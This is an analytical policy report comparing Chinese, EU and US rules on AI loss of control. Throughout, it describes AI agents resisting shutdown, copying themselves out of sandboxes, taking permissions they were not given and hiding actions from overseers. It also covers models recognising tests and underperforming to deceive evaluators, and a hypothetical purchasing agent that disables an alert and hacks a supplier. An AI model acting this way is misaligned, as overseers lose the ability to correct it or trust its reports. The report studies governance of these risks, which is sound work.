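In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control, and says the question calls for attention and vigilance.

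None of the four causes quite covers recursive self-improvement. A laboratory might have obedient systems with sound objectives and still lose track of its own research because its staff approved changes faster than they could understand them, which would be a passive loss of control. Self-improvement would also make the other causes more dangerous, since a flaw in one model could pass into its successor before anyone found it. The committee did not say what would cause the leap in intelligence it imagined in 2025. Recursive improvement would supply a cause, and people could also try to measure it, because the committee describes an acceleration that has already begun.

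The committee retains the older and larger fear that AI may escape human control. In the introduction to its classification of risks, it writes that AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and may even escape human control. It classes this escape as a derivative risk, as it did AI becoming self-aware a year earlier. The preface, the principles and the entries on models and agents do not mention self-awareness, but the topic never belonged in those parts of the framework. Its absence there therefore does not show whether the committee has dropped the idea or still considers self-awareness a way AI could escape control.

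The Chinese wording distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. The committee describes the risk from agents as *xingwei shikong*, or out-of-control behaviour, and the derivative risk as AI breaking away from human control. These roughly match the two halves of Li Qiang's working definition in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. An agent that deletes the wrong files shows out-of-control behaviour, but AI would have broken away from human control only if people could no longer correct such agents in general. The introduction does not explain how the first might lead to the second.

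A report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute where Hu Naying works, shows how both ideas could coexist. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy divided frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and AI developing self-awareness, then ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium-low priority to self-awareness and to loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence, because they would be very severe but were unlikely soon. It ranked severe risks that had already appeared in current systems high. By that method, reports of models resisting shutdown would justify ranking one kind of loss of control higher while keeping self-aware AI near the bottom. TC260 may have reasoned similarly, though it does not cite the academy.

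### The May guidelines on agents

The Cyberspace Administration issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, before the third framework appeared. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026) translates their title as "Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents". Chinese ministries use documents called opinions to steer officials and companies, while penalties normally rest on a law or regulation. The guidelines are therefore stronger evidence of official intentions than a standards committee's framework, but weaker evidence than a statute.

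The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes on its own.

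In the hospitals, staff would discover the problem by noticing that the alert to the finance director no longer worked. They would intervene by pausing the agent's orders, block it by withdrawing its access to the alert settings, and recover by restoring the alert and trying to get out of the exclusive contract. These steps make sense whether the agent had a bad objective, sought more influence or had been compromised by an attacker, so regulators could require them without agreeing on a cause. But the other three steps depend on discovery, so an agent that hides its actions can prevent them from starting.

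The user's final authority is a weaker protection, since the models in entry 2.1.1(d) take permissions without asking. Even if the purchasing agent did ask before breaking into the supplier's database, the rule would do little for the supplier, because the hospitals are the user and would get the savings they had asked for while someone else bore the loss.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A buyer who might read one agent's proposals with care will approve most proposals unread when supervising thirty agents, and the guidelines' rule would become a formality.

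More detailed standards may settle what the duties require in practice. An inspector cannot do much with a duty to "block" improper behaviour until a standard defines which actions are improper and how quickly a developer must block them. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major Chinese standards body that lists eleven threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. Concordia AI interprets the report as a move from one-off warnings about particular agents towards more systematic governance.

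### Xi Jinping on human control

In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, for the first time according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Straits Times reports that he called for close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". The framework uses the same two categories of risk, and its 2025 version had already called for AI to stay under human control. Xi may have adopted the committee's vocabulary, or both may have drawn on the same official language.

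Xi repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He did not name a cause in the words quoted from either September or July. Officials who fear an AI awakening and officials who worry about badly designed tasks could both cite them. Such statements are good evidence that the subject matters politically, but they reveal little about what Chinese leaders think would go wrong.

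Lee asks whose control the phrase refers to, and argues that the party-state worries most about AI weakening the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with threats to political security, including hostile forces that use fake audio and video to stir up unrest, and recommended stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information. Those measures could prevent some misuse, but they would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment.

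The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both safety and security. In the third framework, TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an inherent safety risk, in the same chapter as models that deceive their evaluators. Even if Lee is right about priorities, the technical passages may still be sincere, since a government can worry about censorship first and still want to protect its power grid from an agent that disobeys instructions. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published in May, an analyst judged that Beijing had put the control of AI on its agenda but had not decided what it thought about it. The third framework is more specific about agents than that judgement suggests, though it mentions the larger problem of escape only as a possibility.

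### Whether the remedies moved with the cause

If the committee now thinks that models break rules to finish their tasks, its remedies should have shifted towards better objectives, narrower permissions and tests that a model cannot easily recognise. Some remedies have shifted this way, and others were in place before the committee changed its explanation.

| Step in the 2026 account | Chinese measure that could interrupt it | First appearance |
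|---|---|---|
| A model takes permissions it was not given | Duty to block improper behaviour | May 2026 |
| A model hides its abilities in a test | Tests whose content and setting change | Regular tests in 2025, changing ones in 2026 |
| A model resists shutdown | Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2025 |
| An agent attacks an outside system | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Emergency controls for key sectors in 2024, a broader principle in 2026 |
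| AI research outpaces the people directing it | Attention and vigilance | 2026 |

Principle 1.5 shows the shift most clearly. The committee introduced it in 2025 to guard against runaway risks to humanity's survival. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the same update called for more consensus on a joint response to loss of control, which is a diplomatic task. The 2026 wording begins with out-of-control agent behaviour and adds laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to the call for international consensus. Human survival now appears under principle 1.1, where the committee asks for timely measures against anything that endangers it.

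For the most part, though, Chinese regulators seem to have adopted general engineering controls while the cause of loss of control was still in doubt, and the reported behaviour of models later gave those controls a better justification. Circuit breakers are a natural way to halt an agent that exceeds its permissions, but they never made much sense as a defence against consciousness. The May guidelines also came four months before the framework that explains most fully why agents might need them.

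Officials at the bodies that drafted the framework emphasise testing. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes testing systems throughout their lives, with the content, scope and setting of the tests changing as the technology develops. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, from the Cyberspace Administration's data centre, acknowledges that routine professional testing for poisoned data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails still has gaps.

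Outside checks help when a company wants to hide a bad result, but they help less when the model behaves differently during tests, because a model that recognises tests can mislead the company, the third party and the regulator alike. Changing the test setting makes recognition harder. Evaluators could also compare a model's conduct in tests with records of its ordinary use, which the framework's emphasis on traceability might make possible. The committee warns that such behaviour threatens the validity of evaluations, so it evidently knows that more tests of the same kind would not be enough.

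None of the measures these officials describe would change the goals a model learns, and monitoring and emergency response deal only with the consequences. If the cause is a score that rewards finishing the task by any means, the most direct remedy is to penalise rule-breaking during training and check whether the model has learned to hide it instead of stopping.

TC260 still grades risks by setting, intelligence and scale of use, which fits the new cause less well than the old one. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment has no customers or sector yet, so only its intelligence would raise its grade. The box on cyberattacks suggests that permissions are a large part of the danger, but they are not among the three criteria. An agent with administrator passwords could do more harm than a more intelligent one that can only write text.

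Concordia AI, which runs its own safety evaluations of advanced models, reported on 29 May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The report covered the first quarter of the year, before the agent guidelines, so it does not measure their effect.

Recovery is hardest for open models, which anyone can download and Chinese companies release in large numbers. In entry 2.1.1(b), TC260 acknowledges that people may remove such a model's safety mechanisms and that no developer can repair every copy. According to CCTV News, TC260's response includes a list of prohibited conduct for those who download and use open models. A ban may deter a company from removing the safeguards, but it would not repair copies that people have already altered.

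## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

Unlike China's voluntary guidance, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law that binds developers and carries fines. It deals with loss of control in two sets of rules, one for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as recruitment, policing and running the power grid. Both sets can apply to the same product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its Q&A on the Act that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system.

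Article 55 sets the main duties for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. Article 55 does not mention loss of control, but the Act's preamble and a voluntary code of practice include it among these risks.

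### A borrowed phrase in Recital 110

A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. It creates no duties, but courts and officials use it to interpret the articles that do. According to Recital 110, "international approaches" have so far drawn attention to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the main terms of the Act.

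The phrase is weak evidence that lawmakers had their own theory of how people would lose control, because they adopted wording that governments had already negotiated and attributed the concern to others. The cause it names is misalignment of any kind, whatever the reason. It also doesn't specify whose intent counts. The hospitals' purchasing agent, for example, may have done what a finance officer worried about the next quarter wanted, and the opposite of what the doctors wanted.

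The recital contains other parts of an explanation. Lawmakers list models that copy themselves or train other models as a separate risk, and note that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence systemic risks. A reader could combine these into a scenario in which a misaligned model uses its tools to copy itself beyond anyone's reach, but the recital only lists them, much as TC260 listed its five dangers in 2024.

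### Eight sources of one risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the working groups. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the models with systemic risk.

Appendix 1.4 of that chapter defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition therefore applies whatever the cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that it also doesn't imply the loss is irreversible. The appendix then lists eight things from which the risk "may emerge". Elsewhere, the appendix sorts sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and affordances and context (what it has access to and how people use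 it).

| Source in the code | Kind | Closest of the four causes |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | Goal misspecification |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | Consciousness, but only the functional self-model |
| Self-replication | Capability | Power-seeking |
| Self-improvement | Capability | Power-seeking |
| Deception | Both | Power-seeking or a misspecified goal, as a means |
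| Resistance to goal modification | Propensity | Power-seeking |
| Power-seeking behaviour | Propensity | Power-seeking |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Capability | None of the four |

Misalignment with intent fits goal misspecification well, but misalignment with values can be a different problem. For example, an agent that obeys an order to break the law disregards other people's rights, yet the person who gave the order still controls it.

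Half of the list is closest to power-seeking. Resisting goal modification corresponds to Bostrom's convergent goal of keeping one's present final goals, and self-improvement corresponds to his goal of improving one's own thinking. However, the list does not explain why a model that can copy itself would do so. The drafters seem to have been wary of attributing motives to software. Their catalogue of propensities puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, although the loss-of-control entry omits the marks.

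The entry does not define "self-reasoning", but the catalogue of capabilities explains it as a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, and to know whether it is under evaluation. Researchers call this situational awareness. It is also one of two possible meanings of the Chinese *ziwo yishi*, and European drafters avoided that ambiguity by choosing a term for a testable ability. None of the eight items concerns subjective experience. Self-reasoning is often harmless, as when a model correctly reports that it can't open an attachment, but it becomes dangerous when the model also has a reason to mislead the people testing it.

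The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that recognises a test and underperforms. Such deception hides a bad goal or an attempt to gain power, so it explains how a loss of control could continue more than why it began.

The last item, AI that creates or improves other AI on its own, resembles the recursive improvement that worried TC260 in 2026, and none of the four causes fully covers it.

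The code's definition of loss of control leaves out gradual disempowerment because it concerns people's ability to control "a model". If people can still control each model but society can no longer do without them, nobody has lost control in the code's sense. The code does include the level of human oversight in its general list of risk sources. It also includes concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further systemic risks. A conscientious developer could therefore identify disempowerment, but it would have to decide for itself that the risk met the Act's definition of systemic risk.

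### What a signatory has to do

Suppose the company whose model runs the purchasing agent has signed the code. The company must assess loss of control even if it thinks the danger is remote, because the code requires every signatory to consider this risk and three others, which are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, models how the risk could materialise, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the result in numbers or in words such as "critical".

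The company must also run evaluations that match or exceed the state of the art. Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators might find behaviour nobody predicted. The duty has a basis in Recital 114 of the Act, which calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the recital in its guide to the Act.

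The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it sets measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It adds a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or a safeguard fails. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to recall a model already on the market.

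The code lets the company choose its safeguards, provided they are appropriate and hold up against people trying to defeat them. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving a few vetted users access first.

Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. The company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if an early search fails to find anyone qualified. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 working days. A company that finds no one qualified must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

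The company must report an incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Loss of control has no separate deadline. If the purchasing agent disabled the alert and the finance director noticed before anyone was harmed, this would be at most a "near miss", which the company should take into account in its later assessments. If a patient died because a ventilator had no spare parts, the ten-day limit would apply. The company does not have to explain why the model acted as it did until the final report, which is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

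### Duties that depend on the source

The main steps are the same whether a model has a bad objective or tends to seek more power, but a few narrower duties depend on the source of the risk.

The code requires companies' evaluators to use techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them by hiding its abilities. Companies must also run models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model self-replicates by copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. If a model does so anyway, the five-day deadline applies. The code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

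Companies that use AI to improve AI mainly have a duty to disclose it. In its report to the AI Office, a company must describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave and which instructions should take priority. This helps with misalignment, because an inspector needs a written record of the makers' intent to judge whether a model departs from it. No duty specifically addresses power-seeking or resistance to goal modification.

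The security measures, including the sandbox, do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but less sense for a model that copies itself, because the escaped copy can do damage even if a better model is freely available.

The code's acceptance tiers fit its list of sources poorly. The first source listed is misalignment, which is a propensity, but companies must define their tiers for loss of control by capability, and including propensities is optional. Starting with capability is reasonable, because a model that cannot copy itself will not do so whatever its goals are, and a tendency is easier to hide than an ability is to fake. But two models that plan and write code equally well could fall into the same tier even if one of them regularly conceals its failures.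 The company has to consider all of its evidence before it proceeds, so a bad result could still stop a release, but it does not have to say in advance how much concealment would be too much.

### A broad list and the order of remedies

Supporters of the code praise its breadth. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the code expands current practice by requiring companies to consider a model's propensities and access to tools as well as its capabilities. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the catalogues of sources "pretty state-of-the-art".

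A broad list is also useful because nobody could have known in July 2025, when the code was finished, which mechanisms would matter in later models. A law that named a single cause might have excused companies from looking for others. Under the code, a company that discovers a ninth mechanism still has to deal with it, because the code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do and its list of sources is explicitly incomplete.

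The disadvantage matters when a company has to choose a remedy. If the purchasing agent renewed the exclusive contract because its score counted only invoices, the company and the hospitals should first correct the score. If it did so to make itself harder to replace, they should first reduce its permissions. The code gives no order of priority and joins its example safeguards with "and/or", so a company could choose a filter on the model's output because it is cheap. A filter that catches dangerous instructions would probably let an ordinary-looking contract renewal through. The code does mention that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify, and a company must disclose such limitations of its safeguards.

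*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) instead criticizes the code for lacking a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight, and finds that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment within the model. For example, the code uses the word "reliably" without specifying whether a model that ignores one shutdown command in ten thousand is still under control. For AI that companies use internally, the paper favors a test of whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt what happens. The hospitals would fail the audit and reversal parts of this test before anyone tried to switch the agent off, because the alert no longer worked and the contract was already binding.

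Breadth does more good than harm in the definition, because a narrow list there would create loopholes. The missing order could come from the pathways that companies already have to model. If a company describes step by step how people might lose control of its model, it can show which step each safeguard would interrupt, and the AI Office can check whether the explanation is convincing. The weakness is that the company writes both the pathway and the explanation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which complained that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

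### Article 14 and the person in charge

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

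The article also requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the closest the Act comes to naming a cause of passive loss of control.

The remedy can address this cause in a single decision but may fail to over several years. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A nurse who knows the system's limits sees that it has ranked a patient too low and moves the patient up, as Article 14 intends. Over the next two years the ranking is nearly always right, so the hospital halves the number of nurses who review it, and new recruits never learn to rank patients without it. The stop button still works and everyone has been trained on automation bias, but nobody could take over if the system failed. Barrett and colleagues describe an "accumulative"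 loss of control, in which vulnerabilities build up until an event triggers it. A check on individual decisions can miss this buildup because each decision may look acceptable.

Some of the wording could support a stricter reading. A regulator might argue that a nurse with five seconds per patient lacks the "necessary support", or that halting the system does not leave a ward in a safe state if the staff cannot work without it. On that reading, the hospital would have to ensure that its staff kept some of their old skills. But Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to record how often staff overrule the system or to practise working without it. It also does not address a whole sector becoming dependent on such systems at the same time.

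The Act requires a stronger check in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This reduces the chance that one careless official causes a wrongful arrest, but it still covers only a single decision, and both officials may trust the system for the same reason.

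Article 14 offers less protection against a system that resists being stopped. It requires the provider to build a stop procedure, but does not require that procedure to run separately from the system's own software, as the Singaporean advice on kill switches recommends. Article 14 would probably not cover the hospitals' purchasing agent, because buying supplies is not on the list of high-risk uses. The code would cover the agent's underlying model, but would not require the hospitals to keep anyone who could place an order by hand.

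### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in August.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

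The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it believed the code would slow innovation. Developers who do not sign must still comply with the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, have to show by other means that they do.

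Enforcement has so far consisted of formal requests for information, the first of which the AI Office sent on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations from test environments that summer. The topics include security, and in particular whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early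 December. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so whether it covers these cases is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides from a Euronews report. The lawyer Barry Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market.

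Even under the Commission's interpretation, the AI Act could not be enforced if a model resisted shutdown inside its developer's laboratory and harmed nobody outside. The code's signatories, however, have agreed to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Their voluntary commitments therefore go further than what the Act may be able to compel during the period when a developer may first discover that it cannot control a model.

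## American state laws, bills in Congress and presidential orders

On 29 September 2025, California enacted a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and two US senators introduced a bill to test advanced AI in a federal programme. Both texts describe loss of control by what an AI system does, and neither has a list like the European code's, which gives eight sources. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026) noted that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, which left AI subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. That was still true in early December 2026. The federal texts on loss of control are therefore bills, presidential orders and voluntary commitments.

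### Evading control in California

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals with loss of control in two definitions that require very different amounts of harm.

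One definition is of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
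- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A model that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach is evading control, whether it has a bad objective, seeks power or has become conscious. But "evading" implies that the model does something to get away. If the hospitals' staff stop reading the purchasing agent's orders, the agent is not evading anyone. The item on unsupervised conduct comes closer to covering passive loss of control, because it applies whatever the reason for the lack of supervision. However, it covers only cyberattacks and the listed crimes, so it would not apply if the agent's lawful orders left the hospitals without ventilator parts.

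The other definition, of a "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report. It includes loss of control of a frontier model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury to at least one person. The law does not define "loss of control". The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

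The remaining type of incident is the only one that developers must report even if it causes no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The rule covers only the developer's own controls. The purchasing agent disabled an alert meant for a customer's finance director, so the incident would not be reportable even if the agent had hidden what it did. A developer would also not have to report a model that openly ignored every command for a week but hurt nobody.

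Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to explain why the model acted as it did, although the European code requires that explanation in a company's final report. The office could therefore learn how often models deceive their developers without learning why, for example whether a badly chosen reward was the cause.

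Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The framework must cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. California's law therefore covers AI use inside the company, where the EU's AI Act may not apply. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the law does not require a shutdown mechanism.

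The legislature comes closest to naming a cause in its opening findings. They list loss of control, alongside hacking and biological attacks, among the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" that may arise unless companies develop AI with diligence and reasonable precaution. Loss of control presumably counts as a malfunction. The findings thus treat it as a matter of careful engineering, but they don't distinguish a badly specified goal from a safety filter that fails. The law's definition of an AI model mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for goals that nobody wrote down, but its definition of an incident doesn't use this idea.

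California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of several terms every year, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer." "Loss of control" is not one of those terms, so the courts may have to decide what it means. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by the company's models, so the courts already have one case about runaway agents.

### New York's shorter deadline

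New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment left the main transparency duties largely intact but applied additional transparency duties only to developers above a revenue threshold, as California does.

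The two states also define the danger in much the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both laws with a June 2026 federal draft. Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident. Critical safety incidents generally require actual harm, and both laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as one.

New York's law differs mainly in its shorter reporting deadline. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items as the report's required contents. A faster report helps officials limit the damage, but after three days a company is even less likely to know why its model misbehaved, and none of the four items requires it to find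 out.

MultiState also notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. If a model repeatedly sabotaged its own shutdown, with no injuries and no deception, the company might not have to report this in either state. An engineer who saw it happen in California could still report it, because the law there provides for protected reports from employees, which the attorney general can pass on to other authorities.

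### Seven ways to lose control

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which defines loss of control much more broadly. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario".

| What the system does | Minor case that would qualify | Serious case |
|---|---|---|
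| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot asked for 100 words writes 120 | An agent told to stop keeps working |
| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A shop's chatbot offers a refund against store policy | An agent breaks into a supplier's database |
| Alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A coding agent raises its own time limit by a minute | An agent switches off its monitoring |
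| Operates beyond its intended scope | A recipe assistant answers a tax question | A system that forecasts electricity demand starts switching power stations off |
| Pursues goals its makers did not intend | A game-playing agent collects keys and ignores the chests | The purchasing agent lets ventilator parts run out to improve its score |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | A small research model edits a shutdown script in a sandbox | A model copies itself elsewhere before its operators can stop it |
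| Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None, because the wording requires harm | An unexpected failure stops deliveries to thousands of hospitals |

Read literally, the definition requires harm only in its last item. A developer's lawyer might argue that "otherwise" implies that the first six items must also harm humanity. That reading would exclude the overlong answer, but also nearly every real failure, since few harm humanity as a whole. On the literal reading, the definition sets no minimum for how serious or lasting a failure must be. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, uses the term only where there is no clear path to regaining control.

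The item on unintended goals comes closest to describing a cause. It covers goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation without distinguishing them, although the first calls for a better objective and the second for more varied training. It also fits poorly with the bill's definition of AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives". A developer could argue that a system pursuing a goal no human had defined was not AI under the bill, even though this is the kind of system the senators would most want to test.

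The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. This overlaps with the sixth item in the table. The definition implies that a system can have objectives it hides from its makers, but does not specify how it would acquire them.

None of the seven items covers passive loss of control. If the hospitals' agent follows every rule while the experienced buyers retire, none of the items applies. The senators do include something like gradual disempowerment in their broader category of "adverse AI incident", which covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as loss-of-control scenarios, scheming and threats to critical infrastructure. Like TC260 in 2025, they recognise the economic danger but do not treat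 it as a way of losing control.

### A test that nobody has to pass

The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for systems above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. Any developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

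The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an adverse incident, give the developer a report, and recommend ways to contain the system. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for licensing. It would also have to propose what to do if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one option. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

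A developer would have to take part in the programme, but release would not depend on the results. If a model subverted its shutdown in every test, the company could still sell it, provided it had cooperated. The senators say they want to gather evidence on which Congress can later base regulation, which makes their broad definition easier to defend. Testers would use the seven items as a list of things to look for, and it would do a company little harm if they also recorded that its chatbot writes too much. The same list would be a poor basis for a fine or a shutdown order, because officials could then act against almost any product.

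The required tests fit the definition less well. The department would have to try to trick models into ignoring their restrictions, which is called jailbreaking, using techniques at least as strong as those it expects in the real world and testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Such tests show whether a criminal could misuse a model, but most of the seven items concern what a system does by itself. To investigate those, testers would have to watch how a system behaves on long tasks when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. The bill would let the department run such tests but would not require them.

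Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026. In Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they cite "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites and systems. They wrote their definition almost a year before these incidents, but it is broad enough to cover them.

### Presidential texts and national security

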